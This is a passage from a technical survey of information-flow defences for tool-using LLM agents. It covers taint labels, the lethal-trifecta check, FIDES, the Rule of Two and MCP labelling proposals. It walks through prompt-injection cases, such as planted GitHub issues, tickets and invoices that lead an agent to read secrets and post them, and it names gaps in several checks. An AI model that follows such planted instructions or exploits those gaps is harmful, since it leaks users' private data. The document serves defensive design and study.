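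A confidentiality rule forbids private data from reaching a public sink, whether or not S contains U. The host therefore refuses `send_email` as soon as S contains P. This rule stops every call that the trifecta rule stops, and it also stops accidental leaks. A host that uses the trifecta rule relies on the model to handle private data sensibly as long as no stranger has had a chance to give it instructions, which the model failed to do in the calendar case.

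In the same example, the confidentiality rule also makes the host block the email that Bob needs, because the new meeting time comes from the calendar too. By then, the agent has already moved the meeting. The same problem can arise in much office work, which consists of reading something private and telling someone about part of it.

Edison Watch's *OpenEdison* describes a gateway for MCP tools that applies both rules. The gateway blocks an external call once the session has read both private data and untrusted content. It also gives each tool a level (PUBLIC, PRIVATE or SECRET), remembers the highest level the session has reached and blocks any write to a lower one. The two rules can give different results. Suppose an administrator rates a tool for emailing clients as PRIVATE. A session that has read PRIVATE data may use the tool under the second rule, but the first rule blocks the call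 if the session has also read untrusted content. *OpenEdison* acknowledges that the algorithm can be restrictive and asks for human intervention too often.

### Bernstein's capability matrix

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates command-line coding agents, uses the static check. Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* explains that the declarations are in text files separate from the tools. Each entry has a tool's name and a list that can include `private_data` (P), `untrusted_input` (U) and `external_comm` (E). Before starting an agent, Bernstein takes the union of the lists for the agent's configured tools and refuses to start the agent if the union contains all three. The documentation's example combines `read_file` (P), `web_fetch` (U and E) and `gh.issue_comment` (P and E). A tool with no entry counts as having all three.

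The check runs in ordinary Python code before the agent's process starts, so an injected instruction can't influence it. Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model* adds that neither plugins nor the setting that relaxes other permission rules can override a refusal. The operator can override one by setting the check to `warn` or `off` instead of `enforce`. The documentation recommends `warn` for trying out a new workflow and `enforce` for production. Bernstein records the tools and their combined capabilities in all three modes.

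Bernstein runs each coding agent through an adapter, which has its own declaration. Sixteen of the 19 bundled adapters declare P, U and E, because an unrestricted coding agent can read the repository, fetch web pages and push code. Taken literally, the rule would block these sixteen from starting even with no other tool configured, and the documentation mentions no exemption. It advises operators to restrict adapters with a list of allowed tools or narrower credentials where the use case permits. A project's own declarations override the bundled ones, so an operator who has cut an agent off from untrusted content could declare its adapter without U. However, the documentation's sample violation report lists the agent's three tools and no adapter, which suggests the check may leave adapters out of the union. If so, these agents will start, but the check will miss whatever they can do without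 a declared tool.

Some of the bundled labels also understate the risk of a tool. `fs.read`, which reads files, has only P, and `shell.exec` has P and E. An agent with both has {P, E} and passes the check. But Bernstein's definition of untrusted input includes the README of a downloaded dependency, which `fs.read` can open. The attack on Claude Code that sent keys out through `ping` needed only a file with planted instructions and a shell. Bernstein's check would have let an agent with these two tools start, even though the algorithm works correctly.

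Bernstein lists other gaps. The check can't distinguish a comment on a public issue from one on a private issue, because it doesn't look at arguments. It also can't detect network traffic outside the declared tools, so the documentation recommends network isolation and a sandbox.

### SAMOS and the refused read

Ntousakis built SAMOS as a gateway between the host and its MCP servers. Every tool must carry two labels, `read_confidentiality` and `write_confidentiality`, each set to high or low. A tool that opens private repositories has a high read label, and a tool that writes only to public ones has a low write label. The tool's developer supplies the labels, and whoever deploys the server can change them. Five optional annotations list the network addresses, file paths, environment variables, programs and software libraries that the tool needs. The deployer can turn these into sandbox restrictions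 so that, for example, a tool for adding numbers gets no network access.

The SAMOS gateway keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it as the agent calls tools. In the GitHub attack, reading the public issue sets the level to low. When the planted instructions then lead the agent to try to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the read, whereas the running check acts only at the later write.

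Blocking the read depends only on the labels for reading. It keeps the private data out of the model's input, so the data can't escape through a sink that somebody forgot to label. Both basic checks would fail here if `create_or_update_file` didn't declare E.

But SAMOS also refuses sessions that send nothing. A developer fixing an ordinary bug might ask an agent to read a public bug report and then find the fault in the company's private code. The gateway would stop the agent from reading the code. The agent could read the private code first, but the thesis doesn't trace that order. The gateway would then have to keep the session at high when the agent reads the public report, and refuse any write to a public destination. If the public read lowered the level, the private code already in the model's input could leak.

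The single scale also mixes up who may see a text with who wrote it. In the GitHub case, low confidentiality is a good sign that a text is untrusted, because anyone can file a public issue. But the official manual for a programming language is just as public, and reading it would block the agent from reading private code for the rest of the session. An email from a stranger sits in a private inbox, so it is labeled highly confidential even if it contains an attack. SAMOS would then let the agent read other private data and could stop the leak only at the sending tool.

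`get_file_contents` can read both public and private repositories, so no single read label fits it. Ntousakis suggests that the tool report the confidentiality of each repository it reads, or that developers split it into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. When a confidential session needs public information, he proposes having a different agent get it in a separate low-confidentiality session. This keeps the private data away from the public sources, but the answer is still outside text and may contain instructions.

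### Four verdicts and a model check

Doshi and colleagues start from what could go wrong with a particular agent. They use a method from safety engineering, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to list the people an agent affects, what each could lose and which behaviour would cause the loss. For the calendar agent this produces two specifications. An email must leave out anything private to its recipient, and after each `update_event` the agent must send one email to every attendee. Software outside the agent intercepts each tool call and applies four kinds of rule:

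- A blocklist rule refuses a flow, such as private data going into `send_email`.
- A mustlist rule requires one, such as the email to each attendee after an update.
- An allowlist rule lets a flow proceed without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- A confirmation rule asks the user, for example whether an email should include private information.

The basic checks can only prevent calls, whereas the mustlist requires them. Combining a mustlist with a blocklist takes care because the two can conflict. The strictest policy that Doshi and colleagues consider forbids `send_email` after `list_events`. But the agent has to list the events to find a clash, so whenever it moved a meeting, it would have to email the attendees without being allowed to. They suggest looser options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, allowing approved templates,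 or asking the user only about recipients outside the company.

The first specification is also more fine-grained than P. Bob attends the meeting, so its details aren't private to him, but the medical appointment is. To supply such information, the researchers would require MCP tools to carry tags for capabilities, confidentiality and trust level. A tag for personal information can be set to "unsure", in which case the software asks the user, whereas a yes/no field would force the tool's author to guess.

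They tested the idea in Alloy, a program that takes a logical description of a system and searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Alloy quickly found a sequence in which private data ended up in an external email, but found none once the policies were added. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants, so the policies weren't preventing leaks just by refusing everything.

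This result applies to a small model whose labels are assumed to be correct. The researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The model also treats a user's confirmation as making a flow safe, so the result offers no protection when a user approves a flow without reading.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for developers that resembles the trifecta check. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs, [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should act only under supervision, normally with a person approving its actions.

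[A] is the same as U, but [B] and [C] are broader than P and E. The Rule of Two therefore covers an injected instruction to delete files on a company server, which the trifecta leaves out. MCP's existing hints are more useful here than for the trifecta. A host can approximate [C] by counting every tool that is open-world or not read-only, although there is still no hint for [B]. Meta suggests that tools could declare a Rule of Two configuration, so that developers know whether a call will succeed, fail or need approval.

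Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer can let it read only messages from trusted senders, which removes [A], or run it in a test environment without real data, which removes [B]. The developer can also restrict new messages to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft, which addresses [C].

The rule also allows an agent to change configuration within a session. Meta's example starts with [A] and [C] while the agent uses the internet, then switches irreversibly to [B] by disabling communication before the agent opens internal systems. For data theft, this is the running check, because S contains U, the private read adds P, and no send can follow. But [C] also covers changes to systems, and an instruction picked up on the web stays in the model's input after the switch and could lead the agent to alter the internal systems. The developer has to disable or supervise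 those changes as well.

Meta says the rule isn't sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes. The calendar agent complies with the rule because it has [B] and [C] but no untrusted input.

### Keeping the state without MCP sessions

The running check only works if calls can be grouped by conversation. The host can group them and store S with each conversation. A gateway receives a stream of calls, and since July 2026 MCP has had no session identifier to group them by.

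The old identifier would have been a poor basis for security. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed it, reports that session length varied between applications. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one session from launch until the user quit. A gateway that stored S under this identifier would have begun each ChatGPT call with an empty state and never found P and U together. With a desktop application, it would have merged all the user's conversations, so reading a web page in one could have caused it to block an email in another. SAMOS starts a new session whenever a client connects to a server, so it would need a different rule for starting sessions under the current protocol.

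Alexander suggests that gateways that relied on the identifier to route requests use the authenticated user or a header that the gateway issues instead. The user's identity is safe but crude for tracking taint, because it again merges all of that person's conversations. A header works better if the host sends the same value throughout one conversation and a new one for the next, but the protocol doesn't require this. Model Context Protocol (2026) also standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, which engineers use to follow a request through several systems. These identifiers could link calls too, but a host that began a new trace at every turn would reset the state each time.

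Servers that need to remember something between calls now issue a handle, such as a `basket_id` for a shopping basket, and the model passes it back as an argument. The Model Context Protocol maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the model can see the handle and use it across tools. But if the model carried the handle to S, its own security record, an injected instruction could tell it to ask for a new handle. The host or gateway therefore has to keep S where the model can't change it.

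The same revision makes the static check more reliable because a server may no longer change its tool list as a side effect of another call. Under the old rules, Alexander's example of a database server could add its `query` tool only after the agent had called `connect_database`, when the host might already have computed the union. The list can still change for other reasons, such as a new version of the server, and the host must then recompute the union.

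### Sub-agents and stored memory

An agent can delegate part of a task to other agents, each with its own context. *SafeFlow* (2026) gives an example with three agents. Agent A reads an SSH configuration file, which holds settings for logging in to other machines, and sends a fragment to agent B. B rewrites it and passes it to agent C, which prepares an email. No step looks wrong on its own, and C has never opened a private file. SafeFlow copies the labels with every delegated task and message, so C's email is still labeled as involving a sensitive read, and the software stops it before it is sent.

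In the running check, a sub-agent should therefore start with its parent's S, and the parent should add the sub-agent's S to its own when it receives the answer. If several sub-agents work in parallel, the parent needs the union of all their states. MCP never settled whether a sub-agent shared its parent's session, so the host has to pass and combine these states itself.

A static check of each agent separately can miss the trifecta. Under Bernstein's bundled labels, one agent could have `github.fetch_issue` (U and E) and `fs.write` (no capabilities), and a second could have `fs.read` (P) and `git.push` (E). Each would pass the check. If the first agent saves a planted issue to a file and the second reads that file, the attacker's instructions reach an agent that can read private files and publish them.

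Memory that outlasts a session causes the same problem over a longer time. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and saves its details, including an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. A host that started Tuesday's session with an empty S would treat the account number as trusted. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives an example for P, in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and copies it into an operations report on the fourth.

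The labels therefore have to be stored with the data. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, erases its labels when a run ends, and proposes attaching a label to each memory entry so that the label survives into later sessions. In P and U terms, a new entry takes the current S as its label, and reading the entry adds that label to the reading session's S. Because entries can have different labels, a tool such as `read_memory` can't have one accurate fixed label. If a memory store keeps no labels, a cautious host has to treat everything in it as both private and untrusted.

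Loading the whole memory at once would give nearly every session both marks from the start. *AgentKernel* (2026) argues for labelling each item separately for this reason, since a single worst-case label would leave most of the memory unusable. It also keeps memory private to each agent by default and never shares highly sensitive items with other agents automatically. Girrens and Wang go further and show the planning model only a description of each stored item. The software retrieves the value and its original label when it carries out the plan, so an instruction planted in Monday's invoice never reaches the model that plans Tuesday's payment. The label is still needed because the attacker's account number could end up in the payment.

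Starting a new session, which Meta defines as a fresh context window, is therefore a good reason to empty S only if nothing carries over from the old session. When a host shortens a long conversation by replacing it with a summary, the summary derives from everything the session has read, so S must stay the same.

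## Labels that depend on the call and on the data returned

With fixed labels, the running check stops a harmless commit on GitHub as well as the attack, because a tool that can open private repositories must declare P on every call. Likewise, a tool for posting comments must always declare E, even when it posts to a private repository.

Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums) describes the same problem with login permissions. One set of permissions covers everything a tool can do, so GitHub's server has to request access to private repositories even when a user wants only public ones. Worst-case labels can also lead the model to avoid a tool marked as destructive when it could safely use that tool to read.

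A more precise label has to come from the call's arguments or the data it returns. The host must determine where a call will send data before allowing the call, but it can wait until the result comes back to check what the call has read.

### Splitting a tool by destination

An author can replace a broad tool with several narrow ones. Instead of `post_comment`, a server could offer `comment_on_public_issue` and `comment_on_private_issue`. Only the public one needs E, provided that everyone with access to the private repositories belongs to the organisation. On each call, the server looks up the repository and returns an error if its visibility doesn't match the tool. Without that check, an injected instruction could make the model pass a public repository to `comment_on_private_issue`, and the host would not detect an external send.

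Splitting requires no change to MCP and makes fixed labels accurate. An administrator can also leave the public tool out of an agent's configuration, which may let the remaining tools pass the static check.

The method works when there are only a few kinds of destination. An email tool can write to anyone, and no server can offer a separate tool for each recipient. Splitting it into internal and external email tools keeps a salary file away from strangers, but not from a colleague who shouldn't see it. Tools that return mixed results are also hard to split. A search across all of a user's repositories may return a public issue next to a private file, and the tool's developer can't tell in advance which searches will return both. Each split also makes the tool list longer, so the model has more similar tools to confuse.

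### Asking the server before the call

Morrow's SEP-1862, called Tool Resolution, would let the host ask the server about a particular call. The idea comes from the Language Server Protocol, in which a code editor can first receive an outline of an item and later request the details. It would work as follows:

1. In its tool list, the server gives the tool worst-case hints and marks it as one that supports resolution.
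2. When the model requests a call, the host sends a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and the intended arguments.
3. The server returns the tool's definition with hints that apply to those arguments.
4. The host uses these hints to allow the call, ask the user or refuse.

If a proposed `manage_files` call only reads, the server returns `readOnlyHint` as true and `destructiveHint` as false, and the host can skip the confirmation. A host that doesn't support the method keeps using the worst-case hints. Morrow says a host can also skip the extra request if it wasn't going to ask the user for confirmation anyway.

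For a comment tool, the server could set `openWorldHint` to false when the repository is private. It couldn't do anything similar for a file reader, because no hint covers P. In one extension that Morrow discusses, the server would also return the login permission a call needs, which is none for a public repository and full repository access for a private one. A host could then treat the result of any call that needs a login as private.

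However, the `tools/resolve` request can itself leak data. It contains the call's arguments, which for a comment include the text. If an attacker runs the server, they have the text before the host receives the hints. A host that tracks taint would have to check this request as carefully as the call itself. The hints can also go out of date if someone makes the repository public just before the comment arrives. Connor Peet, a Microsoft engineer, asked what the host should do if the returned definition has a different input schema and the arguments it just sent are no longer valid.

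The proposal became a draft in February 2026, after Morrow found a sponsor. An automated message later reminded the sponsor that they had not been active for 18 days. In late November, the proposal was not in the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals.

### Labelling each returned item

No server can describe the results of a search before running it. SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, therefore puts labels on the data a tool returns. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), GitHub and OpenAI wrote it together because of gaps they had run into when using MCP in production. It has five fields:

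- `sensitiveHint` grades the data as low, medium or high.
- `privateHint` marks data as private, which corresponds to P.
- `openWorldHint` has the same name as the hint for tools. On a result, a host can read it as U.
- `maliciousActivityHint` flags suspected malicious activity.
- `attribution` records where the data came from.

A server can label each item in a result separately. If a search returns a public issue and a file from a private repository, the server sets `openWorldHint` on the issue and `privateHint` on the file. The host then updates the session's labels. It keeps the highest sensitivity so far, leaves a yes/no hint true for the rest of the session once any item has set it, and adds each new source to the list.

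After this search, the session has both P and U, as it would with a fixed worst-case label. Labels on individual items make a difference in two cases. If every result is public, the session doesn't acquire P, and the agent can still post a comment. If the results are mixed, the host can withhold the private file from the model and show it only the public issue.

The host also attaches labels to its requests. A server that receives a comment marked private could refuse to post it publicly, which gives some protection if the host fails to make the check. But a label on returned data doesn't show where the next call will send it, so SEP-1913 is designed to work with SEP-1862. Using both, a host could, for example, refuse to pass data marked private to a call marked open-world.

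SEP-1913 is still a draft, and there is little sign of work on it beyond the experimental Python implementation. In mid-June, the README in the Interest Group's repository for experiments contained only a title, according to Ecosyste.ms. The group's charter leaves open whether the Model Context Protocol should have annotations on responses at all.

### How FIDES combines labels

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft worked out in more detail what a host should do with labelled data, and built a system called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be public, secret or a set of people who may read the data.

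When the agent produces something from two pieces of data, FIDES joins their labels. With i for integrity and R for the set of readers, the join is

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂),

where i₁ ⊔ i₂ is trusted only if both i₁ and i₂ are trusted. A summary of two documents is therefore trusted only if both documents are, and only people who may read both may read the summary. FIDES gives the model's output the join of everything in the model's input.

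Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules:

- **Trusted action:** The agent may take a consequential action, such as transferring money, only if the label of the call is trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is in the data's set of readers.

The permitted-flow rule limits where the data can go, but a prompt injection can still influence the agent. The trusted-action rule prevents a stranger from triggering the action, but it lets the agent send private data to a new recipient if the user asks. A developer can require both rules for the most sensitive tools.

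For other tools, satisfying either rule may be enough. The software then refuses a call only if the context is untrusted and at least one recipient isn't allowed to read the data. This is the trifecta rule with a list of names in place of a yes/no answer for E. Like that rule, it would allow the calendar agent's email about the medical appointment, because the context is trusted.

### Checking each recipient

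Microsoft illustrates the permitted-flow rule with a user, Alex, whose agent replies to unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. The readers of each email are its sender and recipients, so after the agent has read both, anything it writes has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore needs approval to reply to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply automatically.

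The same calculation blocks a reply to Priya, because the agent's text might contain something from Marco's email. An agent that reads a whole inbox before answering anyone will soon have only its own user left in the set of readers. It would do better to handle each conversation in a separate context.

The rule also requires the recipients' names, which aren't always among the arguments. A message to a Teams channel contains the channel's identifier but not its members' names. Microsoft's example policy for this tool allows the call if the context is trusted. If it isn't, the policy engine gets the list of the channel's members from the Teams server and compares it with the permitted readers of the message. It allows the call if every member is a permitted reader, and otherwise prompts the user with a list of the members who aren't. The lookup contains only the identifiers of the team and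 the channel, so it reveals less than a `tools/resolve` request, which would include the message.

*APPA* (2026) puts similar conditions in a contract for each tool. The contract can require a minimum level of trust and an authorised audience. It also records the label that the tool's result is expected to add, so the software can take it into account before making the call.

### Hiding data in variables

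Once a stranger's email is in the model's input, the whole context is untrusted. FIDES can avoid this by keeping the email out of the input. The approach comes from Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023, which separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. In FIDES, it works as follows:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each field with the label of the context.
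2. If a field wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive, the planning model sees it as usual.
3. Otherwise the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
4. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call. The software inserts the contents when it makes the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send their last three emails to a colleague on Slack. The planning model calls `read_emails`, receives the name `#read_emails_0`, and passes it to `send_message`. It never sees the emails, so instructions hidden in them can't change the recipient. The policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. Girrens and Wang use a stricter test in *SPA*, rejecting a call if any argument isn't trusted enough for the tool.

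If the user wants a summary, the planner passes the variable holding the emails to a quarantined model, which can read them but has no tools. The summary goes into another untrusted variable. An attacker can still spoil the summary, for instance by instructing the quarantined model to return an empty one, but can't make the agent call a tool.

Tasks are harder when the next step depends on the hidden text. If the user asks the agent to check an email for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planner has to be told whether there is a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and reveal only that answer to the planner. The label records the answer's type as well as its source, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text. A yes or no is too short to contain malicious instructions, but the attacker can still choose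 the answer and controls the meeting details that the agent copies from the email.

FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If an agent books an appointment at a clinic only when a private test result is positive, anyone who sees the booking can infer the result. To prevent this, FIDES would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after a private read, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

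Other researchers try to label the model's output more precisely without hiding anything. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that it doesn't inherit the labels of the rest. But it isn't obvious how to divide the input for such methods. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a model processes a stream of tokens (pieces of words) and nothing in the stream marks which stretches should share a label.

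### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They compared FIDES with a basic planner, which puts every tool result directly into the model's input. They paired each user task with every attack in the same setting and assumed that the attacker knew which tools the agent had. They ran both planners with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, two models from 2024.

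AgentDojo has no security labels, so the researchers added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. For example, if one attack was in the body of an email, they treated all email bodies as untrusted. No attack could therefore arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted, though such an attack could easily happen in practice.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. These figures come from a manual review, which excluded some cases that AgentDojo had counted as successes. In some, the policy had blocked the tool call. In others, the attack only changed the agent's text, for example by making it recommend a certain hotel. FIDES isn't designed to stop such manipulation.

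The checks alone stopped the attacks, so hiding data helps by letting the agent complete more tasks. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack. The last column is the plain average of the four settings.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
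| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic, checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

The checks reduce the share of tasks completed, and FIDES recovers 8 points of that loss with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Even with o1, its completion rate is 23 points lower than an unprotected agent's. FIDES does worse than the basic planner on travel tasks, where the policy allows many tools to run in an untrusted context, so hiding the data brings little benefit and makes the task harder for the model. This gap with the basic planner is much smaller with o1, which handles variables better.

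A better model could close only some of the remaining gap. The researchers classified the tasks by whether an agent can choose its actions without seeing untrusted data. It can in about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks, and o1 already completes roughly that share in both settings. Many of the other banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. In the workspace and travel settings, the share is at least 90%, so a better model has more room to improve there. The planner can also learn to choose steps that need fewer approvals, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* discusses.

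Hiding data can also lead the agent to guess. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, and the agent didn't look at them. It decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the agent violated no policy.

The experiment left out two parts of the design. The software created variables for untrusted data but not for private data, and it didn't restrict the quarantined model to fixed types of answer. The results therefore provide no evidence on how well the yes/no technique works.

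### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software library for building agents. FIDES is an experimental feature for Python. Microsoft's documentation classifies data as trusted or untrusted, and its confidentiality as `public`, `private` or `user_identity` (for personal data and credentials).

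Developers describe their tools in three main ways. A tool that returns data can attach a `security_label` to each item. For a tool that sends data, developers can set `max_allowed_confidentiality`, the highest confidentiality level it accepts. If a tool shouldn't act on instructions from untrusted sources, they can set `accepts_untrusted` to false, and the framework refuses to run it in an untrusted context.

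The documentation's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a public issue with hidden instructions to read `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, and post its contents as a comment. The planning model sees the issue's text and is fooled. The context begins as trusted and public.

| Call | Label of the result | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
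| `read_issue` | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | allowed |
| `read_file(".env")` | trusted, private | untrusted, private | allowed |
| `post_comment` | – | – | refused |

The framework allows `read_file` because reading the file doesn't send it anywhere, but the result makes the context private. `post_comment` accepts only public data, so the framework refuses the call or, with the setting in the example, asks the user to approve it. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, `accepts_untrusted` would have stopped `write_file` once the issue was in the context.

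The documentation is inconsistent about what blocks `post_comment`. The introduction can be read to mean that untrusted content alone blocks it, but in the walkthrough the private file does. The difference matters because an agent that couldn't comment after reading an issue would be little help in answering bug reports. Developers can check what their own configuration does by turning enforcement off and looking at how the framework labels each call.

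The example also contains a fixed label that causes needless refusals. `read_issue` checks whether the repository is public before it labels the issue, but `read_file` marks every file as private. The agent has `read_file` so it can quote relevant code, but after reading even a public source file, it needs approval to post the quotation. `read_file` could avoid this by making the same check as `read_issue`. Forgetting the label would be worse, because the framework treats unlabelled results as untrusted but public. The contents of `.env` would then count as public, and the comment would be posted.

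The framework has only three levels of confidentiality, so it can't express the rule that protects Priya's sales figures. An email tool that accepts private data would accept it for Marco as well.

### Sending the labels through MCP

Agent Framework's labels work for tools that a developer writes for one agent. For tools on MCP servers, Microsoft puts the labels in the `_meta` field of requests and results. These labels can list individual readers and can apply to a whole result or a single field. GitHub's MCP server can already return labels for a whole result if the user turns the feature on. It marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. Marking private content as trusted is risky if a private repository contains code copied from elsewhere, since instructions hidden in that code would also count as trusted.

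GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental mode that uses these labels. It updates the context's label after each result and enforces policies for some of the tools on GitHub's server, but not yet for other servers. Microsoft has published a gateway that can add labels for servers that return none. For each tool, someone must supply an output schema, a function that computes the result's labels from the arguments' labels, and a policy.

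Microsoft also suggests avoiding that work by using MCP's existing hints. The host would treat results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. It would run a read-only, open-world tool only if all the arguments were public. This would stop `web_fetch` from sending a password in a web address, which a host that trusts `readOnlyHint` alone would allow. But the host would run a read-only, closed-world tool with any arguments, so the password could still get out if the author of a fetch tool had set `openWorldHint` to false by mistake.

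## Tools that declare nothing

Every check described so far depends on labels, and many tools have none. A host faced with such a tool has four main options. It can treat the tool as harmless, assume that it has P, U and E, or ask a person. It can also run the tool, mark the result as unknown, and resolve the unknown only if a later decision depends on it.

### One session under four rules

Suppose a company's support agent has three tools. `read_ticket` declares U, because customers write the tickets. `post_status` declares E, because it writes to the company's public status page. `get_account` returns a customer's address and payment history, so it has P, but its author declared nothing. A ticket arrives with hidden instructions to look up another customer and publish the record. The model calls `read_ticket`, then follows the instructions by calling `get_account` and `post_status`. After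 `read_ticket`, S is {U}.

| Rule for `get_account` | Call to `get_account` | Call to `post_status` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, for comparison | allowed, S becomes {P, U} | refused | no leak |
| Treat as harmless | allowed, S stays {U} | allowed | leak |
| Assume P, U and E | refused | never happens | no leak |
| Ask a person | depends on the answer | depends on what the host asked | either |
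| Mark as unknown | allowed, S is {U} plus an unknown | host must settle the unknown first | leak only if it settles it wrongly |

If the host treats the tool as harmless, it allows the leak and also hides it. The host's records would show that the session read one ticket and published one status update, with no private data involved.

A host that assumes the worst refuses the lookup itself, because a stranger's text is already in the session and `get_account` might read private data and send it out in a single call. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks every legitimate ticket that needs an account lookup. The host would refuse an unlabelled calculator at the same point. Applied strictly, the rule blocks an undeclared tool even on the first call of an empty session, as it does `run_shell`.

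The static check is even stricter. It treats an unknown tool as having P, U and E, so one such tool makes the union {P, U, E} and the whole set fails. Removing other tools doesn't change this. The operator has to label the unknown tool or remove it, as does anyone who runs Bernstein with an unlisted tool.

If the host asks a person, the wording of the question matters. Most users would agree to "Allow `get_account` for customer 4471?" because it looks like ordinary support work. If the host treats the answer only as permission, S stays {U} and the record goes on the status page. "Does this tool return confidential data?" is a better question because the answer is a label, which the host can add to S and reuse in later sessions. Many users won't know the answer, though. Under the compulsory tags that Doshi and colleagues propose, the tool's author would answer first, and the host would ask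 the user only about tags marked "unsure".

Hosts also save users' answers to approval prompts. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, an article about OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, describes an option to approve a tool from a connected app for the rest of the session. If `get_account` came from such an app, a user might approve it for the session before the agent had read any tickets. Codex CLI then wouldn't ask again, even after the agent had read the planted ticket.

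If `get_account` is marked unknown, the host lets it run and records that the session contains data of unknown confidentiality. If the agent then only drafts a reply for a support worker to read, nobody has to determine how confidential the data is. If the agent calls `post_status`, however, the host has to find out whether S contains P, ask someone, or refuse the call, because the policy refuses it only if S contains P.

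An unknown mark can't postpone the question of whether `get_account` itself sends data out, which the host has to settle before the call.

### Cautious defaults that leave out private data

MCP's default values would allow the leak in this session, even though they resemble the worst-case rule. A host can infer U and E from the open-world default, but MCP has no hint for P, and so no default for it. S therefore never contains P, and the host allows the post.

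Microsoft's Agent Framework has a similar gap. In its May announcement, Microsoft described unlabelled tools as trusted and public by default, and asked developers whether the default should be stricter. The default is now untrusted and public, which is stricter about integrity but no stricter about confidentiality. Microsoft nevertheless says in its documentation that a tool someone forgot to annotate "fails closed rather than open".

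A developer can change the default to private. Any unlabelled tool, even a calculator, would then block public posts for the rest of the run.

The documentation also describes a fallback that gives an unlabelled tool's result the combined label of its arguments. This suits tools that summarise or reformat what they receive, but not `get_account`, which takes a customer number and returns the customer's file.

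### Partial labels and casts in APPA

*APPA* builds a complete scheme around the unknown mark. It borrows from gradual typing, which lets programmers mix code that has type declarations with code that doesn't.

A full label in *APPA* is a pair (R, t) of permitted readers and level of trust, and two labels combine as they do in FIDES. Unlabelled data doesn't get a level between trusted and suspicious, because it could turn out to be either. The session has a partial label instead:

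(L, N),

where L is the label established so far and N is the set of sources whose labels are missing. Two partial labels combine as

(L₁, N₁) ∧ (L₂, N₂) = (L₁ ∧ L₂, N₁ ∪ N₂).

When an unlabelled tool returns a result, the software adds the source to N and does nothing more until a check needs the missing label. It then runs a cast, a function that an administrator registered in advance to work out a label for the data. A cast for `get_account` might search the result for names and addresses. Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign. If no cast applies, or if the cast fails or returns a label more permissive than its ceiling, the software refuses the call that needed the label.

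In the support session, this works as follows:

1. After `read_ticket`, L is ({staff, public}, suspicious) and N is empty.
2. After `get_account`, L is unchanged and N is {`get_account`}.
3. `post_status` requires the public to be among the permitted readers. The software runs the cast, which finds an address and returns ({staff}, trusted).
4. L becomes ({staff}, suspicious), and the software refuses the post.

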